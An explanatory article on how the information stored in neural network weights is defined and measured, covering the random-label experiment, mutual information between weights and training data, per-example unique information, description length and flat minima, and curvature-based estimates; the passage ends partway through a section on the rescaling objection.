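# Information stored in neural network weights: how it is measured, and what it says about generalisation and learned structure

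## What it means for weights to hold information about training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function's outputs match the answers in a collection of examples, the training set. The network doesn't use the examples after training, so any information it retains about them is in the weights, whether that is a general rule about what cats look like or the exact wording of one web page. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) start from this observation in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* and warn that even defining the information, let alone measuring it, takes some care.

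### Training and the generalisation gap

Much of the early work concerned image classification. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Given a photograph x, a network with weights w outputs a probability p_w(y|x) for each class y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_w(y|x), where y is the correct class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. The training loss is the average loss over the training set.

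Gradient descent lowers the training loss. At each step, it computes how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased, then multiplies that slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. For example, with a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 becomes 0.48. In practice, the slope is computed from a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The weights start at random values.

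Low training loss doesn't by itself show that a network will work on new examples. A lookup table of every training photograph with its label would label all of them correctly but couldn't label a new photograph. The goal is a low test loss, which is the average loss over examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Many papers use error rates instead of losses, so a network that misclassifies none of the training images and 14% of the test images has a gap of 14 percentage points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that, strictly speaking, the quantity of interest is the true risk, the chance of an error on a new example from the same source, which the test set only estimates.

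### Weights and activations

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. When the input changes, the activations change but the weights stay the same. The weights therefore carry information about past data, and the activations carry information about the current input. For example, if a language model can recite a phone number from a web page in its training set, the number is stored in the weights. A phone number that a user types into the prompt is held in the activations, and no trace of it remains in the network afterwards.

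Achille and colleagues insist on distinguishing information in the weights from information in the activations because most information-theoretic work on deep learning had dealt with activations, and results about one do not carry over to the other without an argument.

### Bits, nats and KL divergence

Entropy measures average uncertainty. For a variable that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

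H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. One nat is 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a label drawn evenly from ten classes has 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats.

The practical meaning of entropy is that no lossless code can use fewer bits per symbol on average. A code gets close to the limit by giving an outcome of probability p(x) a codeword of about −log₂ p(x) bits, so that common outcomes get short words. If the designer of the code had some other distribution q in mind, the words have the wrong lengths, and the average excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

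KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

Recording tosses of the nine-in-ten coin with a code for a fair one takes 1 bit per toss instead of 0.47, a divergence of 0.53 bits. Recording tosses of a fair coin with a code for the biased one takes 1.74 bits per toss instead of 1, a divergence of 0.74 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters. The divergence is never negative, is zero only when the distributions are the same, and has no upper limit. In *LCT*, a paper on compressing the numbers that training keeps in memory, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) considered how many bits it takes to store the exponent, the part of a number that gives its order of magnitude, for values from a heavy-tailed distribution. Each exponent took 2.89 bits with the matching code, but about 80 million with an ideal code for a bell curve, under which very large values are almost impossible.

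Cross-entropy loss is also the length of a codeword, the one for the correct label in a code built from the network's predictions. A network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes therefore has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Entropy is awkward to apply to a finished network because it is a property of a distribution, and a finished network is one fixed list of numbers. Measuring the network's information in bits therefore requires choosing a distribution, such as one over training sets and training runs, or one over the weight settings that a code allows for. Competing definitions of information in the weights differ largely in where that distribution comes from.

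### The random-label experiment

Modern interest in the subject owes much to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one chosen at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane" and there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. They then trained four standard networks on the random labels, using the same settings as for the true ones. Two were convolutional networks (small versions of the Inception and AlexNet designs) and two were plain fully connected networks. All four had reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels without data augmentation or weight decay, two usual precautions against overfitting.

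| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

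The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but on new photographs they did no better than guessing, which gets 10%. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger benchmark with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. The networks also fitted the data when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels.

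This was a problem for the classical account of generalisation. Statistical learning theory bounds the gap by the capacity of the whole class of functions that a learning procedure can choose from. Capacity is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels, and for neural networks it grows with the number of weights. A class that can fit any labels gets a vacuous bound, one that permits an error of 100%. The random-label result ruled out the hope that training reached only a small, well-behaved part of the class. The small Inception network has the same 1,649,402 weights in both runs, yet its gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, so the number of weights cannot explain the difference. Comparing rows of the table leads to the same conclusion, since the larger fully connected network has more weights than Inception and does far worse on true labels.

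Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For 50,000 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has. When they republished the work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they proposed using the experiment to test theories, because a measure that is the same for natural and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation.

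Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the experiment never called for new theory. Gaussian processes, a statistical model much older than current networks, also fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with partly scrambled labels and still predict reasonably well. Decades-old generalisation bounds also distinguish natural labels from random ones. These bounds depend on how far the learned function can be compressed, whatever the size of the function class. Sterkenburg and colleagues agree that counting parameters is a hopeless way to measure capacity, since the family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter and unlimited capacity. But they doubt that the simplicity of an individual function can explain generalisation instead, because the length of its description depends on the language used, and they see no theorem that ties such simplicity to generalisation. The bounds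 Wilson cites appear to be such a theorem, but they hold relative to a prior weighting of functions fixed before seeing the data, so the disagreement seems to be about what justifies that choice.

### Why file size is the wrong measure

Like the number of weights, the size of the file does not measure how much information the weights hold about the training data. At the common 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network takes up 52.8 million bits (6.6 megabytes) before training, after training on true labels and after training on random ones. Before training, the weights hold no information about the training set. After training on random labels, they hold at least 166,000 bits (115,000 nats) about it, or 0.3% of the file size, because the network can reproduce 50,000 labels of 3.32 bits each and the photographs give no information about these labels.

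True labels impose no such minimum, since the photographs largely determine them. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, trained the AlexNet from the random-label experiment with an added penalty on the information in its weights, measured by a KL divergence. The information the network needed to fit random labels grew linearly with the number of examples, while for true labels it levelled off at a value that depended on the dataset and only weakly on the number of examples.

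Some of the surplus in the file is unused precision. Language models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the significant digits. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the exponent has an entropy of only 2.57 to 2.74 bits in several leading open models, so each weight needs about 10.6 bits on average. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. Its compression method shrinks the file to 70% of its original size and recovers every weight exactly.

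The 10.6-bit entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, so it does not measure what the model learned. Shuffling the weights within a layer stops the network from working but leaves the entropy unchanged. Zhu and colleagues calculate that pure noise from a standard bell curve, rounded to the same format, has an entropy of 10.46 bits per value, close to that of the trained language model. Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralZip*, followed four small and medium-sized networks through their first 1,000 training steps from random starting weights. The entropy of the exponents stayed fairly stable under AdamW and Muon, two popular variants of gradient descent, but rose more under a third, Adam, in some of the networks.

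Most of those 10.6 bits can be randomness that was present before training. A new network of a billion weights fills 2 gigabytes in the 16-bit format, and about 1.3 after the best compression of this sort. Yet the architecture and a random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) specify it completely, as *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out. If that network is then trained on a handful of examples, anyone with the seed, the training program and the examples could repeat the run and get the same weights, so the weights cannot have gained more information than the examples contain. *Requential Coding* (2026) observes that such a network must be highly compressible even though its weights are typically neither sparse (mostly zeros) nor low-rank (combinations of a few patterns), the two regularities that compression would normally exploit.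 *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) concludes that direct storage can greatly overestimate the information in the weights, especially for large models trained on relatively little data.

Some weights have no effect on a network's output. If all the connections leading out of a unit have weight zero, the weights leading into it could take any value without changing the output, but the file still stores them at full precision. For this reason, Achille and colleagues reject plain coding length as a definition of the information in weights, and propose measuring how much the loss increases when a weight is perturbed.

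### Three questions

How much information a trained network holds about its training set depends on how that information is defined. One candidate is the mutual information I(W;S), which is how much seeing the weights W reduces uncertainty about the training set S, on average. Others are the length of the shortest adequate description of the weights, the volume of weight settings that perform equally well, and the number of bits a language model memorises per parameter. There is no reason to expect these measures to agree on a given network.

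Evidence is mixed on whether the amount of information stored determines performance on new data. The random-label networks could suggest that it does, since they had to store every label and did no better than chance on new photographs. Harutyunyan (2023), in the thesis *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, cites evidence that memorising wrong labels significantly degrades test performance in typical deep learning, but also that memorisation is the optimal strategy in some settings.

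The last question is whether we can tell what a network has learned from the amount of information in its weights, such as which features it detects in an image or which algorithm it uses to add two numbers. Two networks might store the same number of bits about their training data, one as a rule and the other as a long list of exceptions.

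## Mutual information between the weights and the training set

The mutual information I(W;S) is symmetric: seeing the weights W reduces uncertainty about the training set S by the same amount, on average, as seeing the training set reduces uncertainty about the weights. Let Q(W|S) be the distribution of weights that training on S can produce, and Q(W) the average of these distributions over all the training sets that the data source might have supplied. Then

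I(W;S) = E_S[KL(Q(W|S) ‖ Q(W))],

where E_S is the average over training sets. In coding terms, it is the extra length of recording the weights with a code whose designer knew the data source and the training procedure, but not S.

The training set is drawn at random, and the training run adds randomness through its starting weights and the order of batches. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat training as a noisy channel that takes in a dataset S and outputs weights W. They use the mutual information I(W;S) to bound the generalisation gap, and point out that I(W;S) depends on both the algorithm and the distribution of the data. A single trained network therefore has no I(W;S) of its own. The same weights could have come from a procedure that ignores its data and always outputs them, in which case I(W;S) would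 be zero.

### A network with one weight

Suppose the training set is n = 100 draws from N(μ,1), a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Training outputs a single weight, the average of the draws plus random noise of standard deviation τ. If μ is fixed and known, the average varies between training sets with variance 1/n, and the noise adds τ². For a bell-curve signal in bell-curve noise, the mutual information is half the logarithm of the total variance divided by the noise variance:

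I(W;S) = ½ ln(1 + 1/(nτ²)).

The mutual information is 0.35 nats, or 0.5 bits, at τ = 0.1 and about 3.3 bits at τ = 0.01. Each further tenfold cut in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, because it reveals one more decimal digit of the average. At τ = 0, the mutual information is infinite.

The infinity arises because a real number has infinitely many digits, and without noise the training set determines all of them. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) point out the same problem for any procedure that always finds the unique minimum of the training loss. The weights of a deep network trained with a fixed random seed are also a deterministic function of the training set, so with real-valued data and weights, I(W;S) is typically infinite whether the network generalises well or badly.

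Real computers store weights at finite precision, which removes the infinity. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) notes that I(W;S) equals the entropy of the weights when the procedure is deterministic and the weights are discrete. That entropy is at most log k if there are k possible outputs, so I(W;S) for the small Inception network from the random-label experiment can't exceed the network's file size of 52.8 million bits. But the value now depends on the rounding. Without added noise, I(W;S) for the sample mean is about 5.4 bits when the mean is rounded to two decimal places and 8.7 when it is rounded to three, although the third decimal barely helps predict future draws. In the extreme case, where no two training sets lead to exactly the same weights, the weights identify the training set in principle, and I(W;S) equals the training set's entropy, whatever the network has learned.

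### Information about the source and about the sample

With μ known in advance, the weight has nothing to reveal about it, and the 0.5 bits at τ = 0.1 concern only the accidents of the sample, such as whether these 100 draws happened to average a little above μ. Learning μ is the point of the exercise, though. To count it, suppose that μ is itself random, with a new value from N(0,1) for each training set. The variance of the weight is now 1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.02, of which 0.01 is added noise, so

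I(W;S) = ½ log₂(1.02/0.01) = 3.34 bits.

For estimating μ, chance variation in the sample is also noise, so the information about μ is ½ log₂(1.02/0.02) = 2.84 bits. The remaining 0.5 bits are about that chance variation, as before.

The same split holds in general. If θ stands for whatever distinguishes one possible data source from another, then

I(W;S) = I(W;θ) + I(W;S|θ).

This follows from the chain rule for mutual information, because θ can influence the weights only through the training set. The first term measures the information the weights contain about the source. The second measures the information they contain about the particular sample once the source is known, which is the idea behind unintended memorisation in language models.

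The total can stay almost the same while its two parts change a lot. With 10,000 draws instead of 100, the information about the accidents falls from 0.5 bits to 0.007 and the information about μ rises from 2.84 to 3.32, so the total only falls from 3.34 bits to 3.33.

The split also requires a distribution over sources. If μ had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the weight would hold 6.14 bits about μ. There is no agreed distribution over the sources that could have produced a collection of photographs. Treating the source as fixed sets the first term to zero, so I(W;S) leaves out what a network has learned about cats in general and measures only what it has retained about the sample.

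Harutyunyan splits the information in the weights in a way that doesn't require θ. If X is the training images and Y their labels, then I(W;S) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X), where the second term is the information the weights hold about the labels beyond what the images reveal. The thesis applies this to MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with each label changed to a random wrong digit with probability 0.8. Each label then has 3.26 bits of uncertainty given its image. A procedure that stores none of this label information must get at least 80% of the training labels wrong on average, and one that stores 1 bit per example must get at least 40.5% wrong. The training error rate therefore gives a minimum for the stored information, and calculating it requires knowing the noise in the labels but not the distribution of the weights.

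### Estimating the total

An exact value requires Q(W), and therefore training on many fresh datasets from the same source. Achille and colleagues stress that a single dataset is not enough. Even with unlimited data, there would be too many weights to calculate it. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the problem with lists of random zeros and ones, which stand in for a network's activations. An entropy estimate from 1,000 samples starts to become inaccurate when the lists are about 8 digits long. As the lists get longer, the estimate levels off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however large the true entropy is, because almost every sample is different. For weights, each sample would require a complete training run.

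A large training set adds to the difficulty, and *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm* (2024) calls I(W;S) "nearly impossible to estimate" in that case. Bu and colleagues used 5,000 training runs to directly estimate the information in a classifier with two weights, but only about one training example at a time.

One alternative is to replace Q(W) with a convenient distribution P, chosen in advance. The result is never too low, because

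E_S[KL(Q(W|S) ‖ P)] = I(W;S) + KL(Q(W) ‖ P).

In the example with random μ, taking P to be a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 gives 5.93 bits instead of 3.34. The excess was far larger in an experiment by Achille and colleagues, who trained a model to find the mean of 100 draws, with μ varying between −1 and 1. The model's output depended on the weight through a curve on which many weights give the same answer. They estimated I(W;S) at about 4 nats, whereas a bell-curve P gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, even with its width chosen to give the lowest value. The estimate of 4 nats itself assumes that the weights have a bell-curve spread around the trained value, with a width set by the Fisher information (how sensitive the model's output distribution is to small changes in the weights).

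Another approach is to add noise to training so that the information is finite. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every weight at every step. If the step size is η, the gradient's length is at most L and the noise has standard deviation σ, each step adds at most η²L²/(2σ²) nats. With η = 0.01, L = 1 and σ = 0.01, the limit is 0.5 nats per step, or 5,000 nats over 10,000 steps. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, object that such methods perform worse than the best ordinary training, so the bound applies to a procedure that practitioners would not choose.

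Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, estimate the total for ordinary deep networks from a single dataset. They assume that Q(W|S) and Q(W) are both bell curves, with spreads of the same shape. Up to constants, I(W;S) is then the average of

(w_S − w₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (w_S − w₀),

the squared distance between the trained weights w_S and the centre w₀ of Q(W), measured in units of the spread Σ₀. They approximate Σ₀ from the Fisher information, and take w₀ from an earlier stage of training. The answer has no absolute scale, so it can rank networks but not give a number of bits. There is a deeper problem. They define Σ₀ as the average of (w_S − w₀)(w_S − w₀)ᵀ over training sets, and with that exact Σ₀ the average squared distance always equals the number of weights, whatever the network has learned. Differences between their estimates for the same architecture must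 therefore come from the approximations. The estimates may still track something useful, but they are weak evidence about I(W;S) itself.

### Information about a single example

The information that the weights hold about one training example Z_i depends on what the observer knows about the others. For the noiseless sample mean, Bu and colleagues calculate that I(W;Z_i) = ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), or 0.007 bits for n = 100, even though I(W;S) is infinite. The value is small because the observer doesn't know the other 99 examples, which also affect the mean. An observer who knows S₋ᵢ, the training set without example i, can subtract the contribution of those examples and recover Z_i exactly, so I(W;Z_i|S₋ᵢ) is infinite.

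With noise of τ = 0.1 and μ fixed, both measures of the information about one draw are finite, at 0.0036 bits for an observer who doesn't know the other draws and 0.0072 bits for one who does. Over all 100 draws, they add up to 0.36 and 0.72 bits, while the total information is 0.5 bits. When the examples are independent, the total always lies between the two sums, which can be far apart. For instance, if training on two fair coin tosses outputs only whether they match, the weights contain no information about either toss for someone who doesn't know the other, but one bit for someone who does.

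Harutyunyan and colleagues built a practical measure on the conditional version, which they call unique information. They compare the weights w from training on the full set with the weights w₋ᵢ from training without example i. For deterministic training, the KL divergence between two different sets of weights is infinite, so they add imaginary bell-curve noise with covariance Σ to both. The divergence becomes

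½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ).

In the sample-mean example, including a draw z moves the weight by (z − m)/100, where m is the average of the other 99. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the unique information is (z − m)²/200 nats. This is 0.007 bits for a draw one standard deviation from m, 0.065 bits for a draw three standard deviations away, and zero for a draw exactly at m. Halving the noise would quadruple every value, so comparisons between examples are more meaningful than the absolute values.

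A second version of the measure compares the two networks' predictions on new inputs, so it ignores weight changes that don't affect the output. Retraining once for every example takes a lot of computation, so Harutyunyan and colleagues approximate the network by a function that is linear in its weights and use it to calculate the effect of removing each example. They checked this approximation against actual retraining on tasks with 1,000 examples. Without weight decay, the estimated and actual changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.99 for a wide fully connected network and 0.88 for ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The correlation was only 0.03 for a small convolutional network trained from scratch, so the approximation fails in some ordinary cases.

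Most examples had little unique information, and the highest scores tended to go to atypical or difficult ones. When the researchers gave 10% of the examples wrong labels, these scored much higher on average than the rest. In a task of telling pets from deer, with 4,000 dogs and 200 cats as the pets, the cats scored higher than the dogs. The scores depend partly on the network, and those from two architectures had a correlation of around 0.45.

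In *Laplace Sample Information*, Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) train a network with and without the example, fit a bell curve around each set of weights, and calculate the KL divergence between the two curves. The curvature of the loss sets the width of each bell curve, which is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply. This method avoids both the linear approximation and the free choice of noise. Because it requires retraining for each example, they use a small network that takes its inputs from a larger, frozen one.

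The pattern was similar, with a few examples scoring high and most scoring low. Examples with deliberately wrong labels scored substantially higher on average. Other high-scoring examples included close-up frontal views of ostriches among the birds of CIFAR-10, and a chest X-ray of an adult woman in a dataset of children's X-rays. Scores were also higher in smaller datasets, as they are for the sample mean. With the noise set by curvature, a draw's score there is roughly (z − m)²/(2n) nats, so halving the number of draws doubles it.

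An example with a low score can still be useful. If a training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing either one changes little, so both score low even if the network learned something important from them. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that removing the first of the lowest-scoring examples had little effect on test accuracy. When they removed many, recalculating the scores after every 5% removed helped greatly. But when they removed more than 80% of the examples, removing the lowest-scoring ones reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-scoring ones, because it left a training set with many outliers. Kaiser and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into thirds by score, and their small network reached its best test accuracy when trained on the middle third.

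## Description length: how precisely the weights must be stated

The description length of a trained network is the number of bits needed to state its weights accurately enough for it to keep working. Unlike mutual information, it can be measured with just one network, one training set and a code for the weights.

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, treated description length as the length of a message from a sender to a receiver. Both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then sends the network's weights and errors, which let the receiver reconstruct every output exactly. A more complicated network makes smaller errors but takes longer to describe. The minimum description length principle favours the network with the shortest total message.

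The simplest code rounds every weight to the same fine grid and gives shorter codewords to weights near zero. If the code is designed for weights that follow a bell curve centred on zero, the length of a codeword grows with the square of the weight. Shortening the message then amounts to weight decay, a common training method that penalises squared weights. Hinton and van Camp called using the same precision for every weight "a terrible waste of bits", because many weights could be stated less precisely with little effect on the predictions.

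Their alternative was to make the weights noisy. The sender and receiver agree on a distribution P for each weight in advance, and training produces a distribution Q, which is wide if the weight tolerates a lot of noise. The description length of the weight is then KL(Q‖P). Suppose that P is N(0,1) and Q is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The sender uses random bits to pick a value from Q and transmits it to the nearest millionth, which takes 21.3 bits on average with the code for P. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, they can repeat the training, work out Q, and infer which random bits the sender used. These bits, 18.7 on average, could have carried another message, so the net description length of the weight is 2.6 bits.

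Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with only 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. Without a penalty on the weights, a network with 521 of them had 97% of the squared error of always predicting the average. Noisy weights reduced this to 29%, compared with 32% for carefully tuned weight decay. But the network with the shortest message ignored its inputs and always predicted the average, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their code. They avoided this solution by multiplying the description length of the weights by 0.05 at first and gradually raising the multiplier to 1.

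Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) described the same tolerance geometrically in *Flat Minima*. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight settings with roughly the same error. They place a box around the trained weights, extending Δᵢ on either side of weight i, within which the outputs barely change. Stating the weights to this accuracy takes −Σ log₂ Δᵢ bits plus a constant, so making the box ten times narrower along one weight's axis adds 3.3 bits.

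Their algorithm searches for weights with both a low error and a large box. In one test, networks learned to classify points from 200 noisy examples, and the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks exceeded this limit by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten trained with the algorithm exceeded it by at most 0.25. The algorithm also cut the hidden units from 20 to one, which was enough for the task.

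### Information at level β

Achille and colleagues generalise these ideas. Let L_S(w) be the loss summed over the training set S, in nats. For a distribution P chosen before seeing the data and a distribution Q chosen afterwards, they define

C_β(S; P, Q) = E_{w∼Q}[L_S(w)] + β KL(Q‖P).

The information in the weights at level β is KL(Q*‖P), where Q* is the Q that minimises this sum. Q describes hypothetical noise added to a trained network to measure how precisely its weights must be stated. It does not describe the randomness of training.

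An extra nat of information in the weights is worth including only if it lowers the training loss by more than β nats. At β = 1, C_β is the length of Hinton and van Camp's message. A higher β permits more noise and gives less information, so a single network has a curve of values, one for each β.

Random labels show the effect of β. Storing one label drawn evenly from ten classes takes at least 2.3 nats and lowers the loss by at most 2.3 nats, so memorisation cannot lower the penalised loss when β is above 1. When Achille and Soatto trained AlexNet on random labels with this kind of penalty, it switched sharply from fitting the labels to not fitting them as β increased, as their theory predicted. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used β = 1 on MNIST. The KL term fell to about zero with random labels but made up about half of the message length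 with true labels. They conclude that the weights contain no information about random labels, but this applies only to networks trained to minimise message length. If a network has memorised random labels through ordinary training, its weights must contain information about them.

If Q can be any distribution, the best choice gives each w a probability proportional to P(w)exp(−L_S(w)/β). This choice doesn't depend on which weights training found, so to measure a particular network, Q has to be centred on that network's weights.

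### From one weight to many

For a single weight with P = N(0,1) and Q = N(0,σ²),

KL(Q‖P) = ½(σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The description length is 1.81 nats (2.6 bits) at σ = 0.1 and 4.11 nats (5.9 bits) at σ = 0.01. Once σ is small, halving it adds about one bit. If Q is centred on m instead of zero, the description length rises by m²/2 nats, so a weight of 2 takes an extra 2.9 bits.

For a network with k weights, let P = N(0, λ²I), which gives every weight the same standard deviation λ, and let Q = N(w*, Σ), where w* is a minimum of the training loss. The best Σ depends on how fast the loss rises around w*. For a small change δ,

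L_S(w* + δ) ≈ L_S(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Noise with covariance Σ therefore raises the expected loss by ½ tr(HΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The divergence between the two bell curves is

KL(Q‖P) = ½[tr(Σ)/λ² + ‖w*‖²/λ² − k + k ln λ² − ln det Σ].

At the best Σ, the derivative of ½ tr(HΣ) + β KL(Q‖P) with respect to Σ is zero:

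½H + ½β(I/λ² − Σ⁻¹) = 0, so Σ⁻¹ = H/β + I/λ².

The noise is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, and never exceeds λ. If hᵢ is the curvature in the i-th principal direction of H, and rᵢ = λ²hᵢ/β, substituting Σ back in gives

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ [ln(1 + rᵢ) − rᵢ/(1 + rᵢ)] + ‖w*‖²/(2λ²).

Achille and colleagues left out the ½ in front of δᵀHδ, which has the same effect as doubling every curvature, and subtracted k instead of k/2 in their final result. With their constant, a network whose weights were all zero and had no effect on the loss would contain −k/2 nats, but a KL divergence cannot be negative.

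With λ = β = 1 and leaving aside the ‖w*‖² term, a direction with a curvature of 1 takes 0.14 bits to describe. A direction with a curvature of 99 has σ = 0.1 and takes 2.6 bits, and one with a curvature of 9,999 has σ = 0.01 and takes 5.9 bits. Raising β to 99 reduces the 2.6 bits to 0.14. Because L_S is a sum over examples, doubling the training set roughly doubles the curvatures, which adds about half a bit for every steep direction. Directions with no curvature add nothing to the total, but they matter more when information is defined by volume.

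### Fisher information in place of the Hessian

The Fisher information F gives the effect of a small change δ on the network's output distribution, averaged over inputs:

KL(p_w‖p_{w+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is also the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p_w(y|x) and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. Calculating it therefore requires inputs but no correct labels.

For the summed cross-entropy loss, H equals nF plus a term that depends on the network's errors. Achille and colleagues ignore this term, arguing that it is small when the network classifies almost every training example correctly. But F also shrinks as the predictions become certain. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the error term is multiplied by 0.01 and the Fisher term by 0.0099. Whether the error term is negligible therefore depends on how the network's output curves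 as the weights change. A safer reason to use F is that it never gives a negative curvature, whereas H can when the weights are not at a minimum.

Achille and colleagues used F to test whether stochastic gradient descent favours weights that contain little information. The noise in training grows with the step size divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should help training escape sharp minima. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) with different batch sizes. Smaller batches led to a much lower trace of F, as predicted.

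In another experiment, they trained the network on only the first few classes of CIFAR-10. The trace was lower when there were fewer classes, which they took as a sign that the measure reflects the content of the task. However, two classes also have only 10,000 images instead of 50,000, and are easier to tell apart than ten.

The trace is also only a rough guide to the number of bits. With λ = β = 1, one direction with a curvature of 10,000 contributes 5.9 bits, while 10,000 directions with a curvature of 1 contribute about 1,400 bits in total, even though the trace is 10,000 in both cases.

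The whole matrix can be calculated for a small network. Achille and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of points in a plane, and tracked the logarithm of the determinant of F, which is closer to the KL formula than the trace is. This logarithm rose as the boundary between the classes became more complicated, with small bumps when the network learned a new feature of the boundary. They suggest that learning a feature means passing through a narrow, steep part of the loss surface before reaching a flatter one. The bumps are consistent with this explanation, but one can't tell from the determinant alone which feature the network learned.

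Curvature only partly determines how much the weights reveal about a particular example. To illustrate this, Achille and colleagues pretrained a network on the handwritten digits 2 to 9, then trained it twice to tell 0 from 1, with the same random seed but one example replaced. The two runs ended with weights that were close together compared with the distance over which the loss stayed low, which suggests that the network had stored little about that example. Unique information is based on the same comparison, with the curvature setting the amount of noise.

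### How loose the Gaussian code can be

In Achille and colleagues' experiment with 100 draws, the Gaussian measure was at least 4,000 nats, about a thousand times the mutual information. Smaller batches lowered both the mutual information and the Fisher information, because training then tended to end on flatter parts of the curve that mapped the weight to an answer. Reducing the Gaussian measure can therefore also reduce the mutual information, even when the Gaussian measure is much larger.

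But the Gaussian value seems implausibly large. With the best λ, describing a single weight takes ½ ln(λ²/σ²) nats, averaged over training sets. For one weight to reach 4,000 nats, σ would have to be smaller than λ by a factor with more than 1,700 digits. Either the model had more weights than its description suggests, or the number measures something else.

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for sending the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 to someone who already has the photographs. The total message length for each code includes the bits needed to describe the network.

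| Code | Bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No network, all classes equally likely | 166,000 | 10% |
| Weights stored in 32 bits each | more than 428 million | 92.9% |
| Compressed network file | more than 14 million | 93.3% |
| Noisy weights | 89,000 | below 67% |
| Prequential code | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The noisy-weight code used fewer bits than sending the labels directly, but it compressed best with a small network that classified poorly. The prequential code used about half as many bits as the noisy-weight code and did not send the weights at all. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a network, and the sender and receiver then train the same network on it. They use that network to encode and decode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat.

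The prequential code can also be used to estimate the description length of the final network alone. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the area between the learning curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss is 3.3 bits per label for the first 1,000 labels, 1.3 bits for the next 4,000, and 0.3 bits after that. Subtracting the final loss of 0.3 bits gives an estimate of 1,000 × 3 + 4,000 × 1 = 7,000 bits. Unlike the KL measure, which depends on the final weights, this estimate depends on the whole training procedure, including how quickly the network learns.

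### The rescaling objection

Suppose a network with two weights computes f(x) = w₂ max(0, w₁x) and has one training example, x = 1, with correct output 1. The loss is ½(f(1) − 1)². The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. The loss is zero at both, but its maximum curvature, w₁² + w₂², is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second. Raising w₂ by 0.01 changes the output from 1 to 1.01 at the first setting and from 1 to 1.1 at the second.

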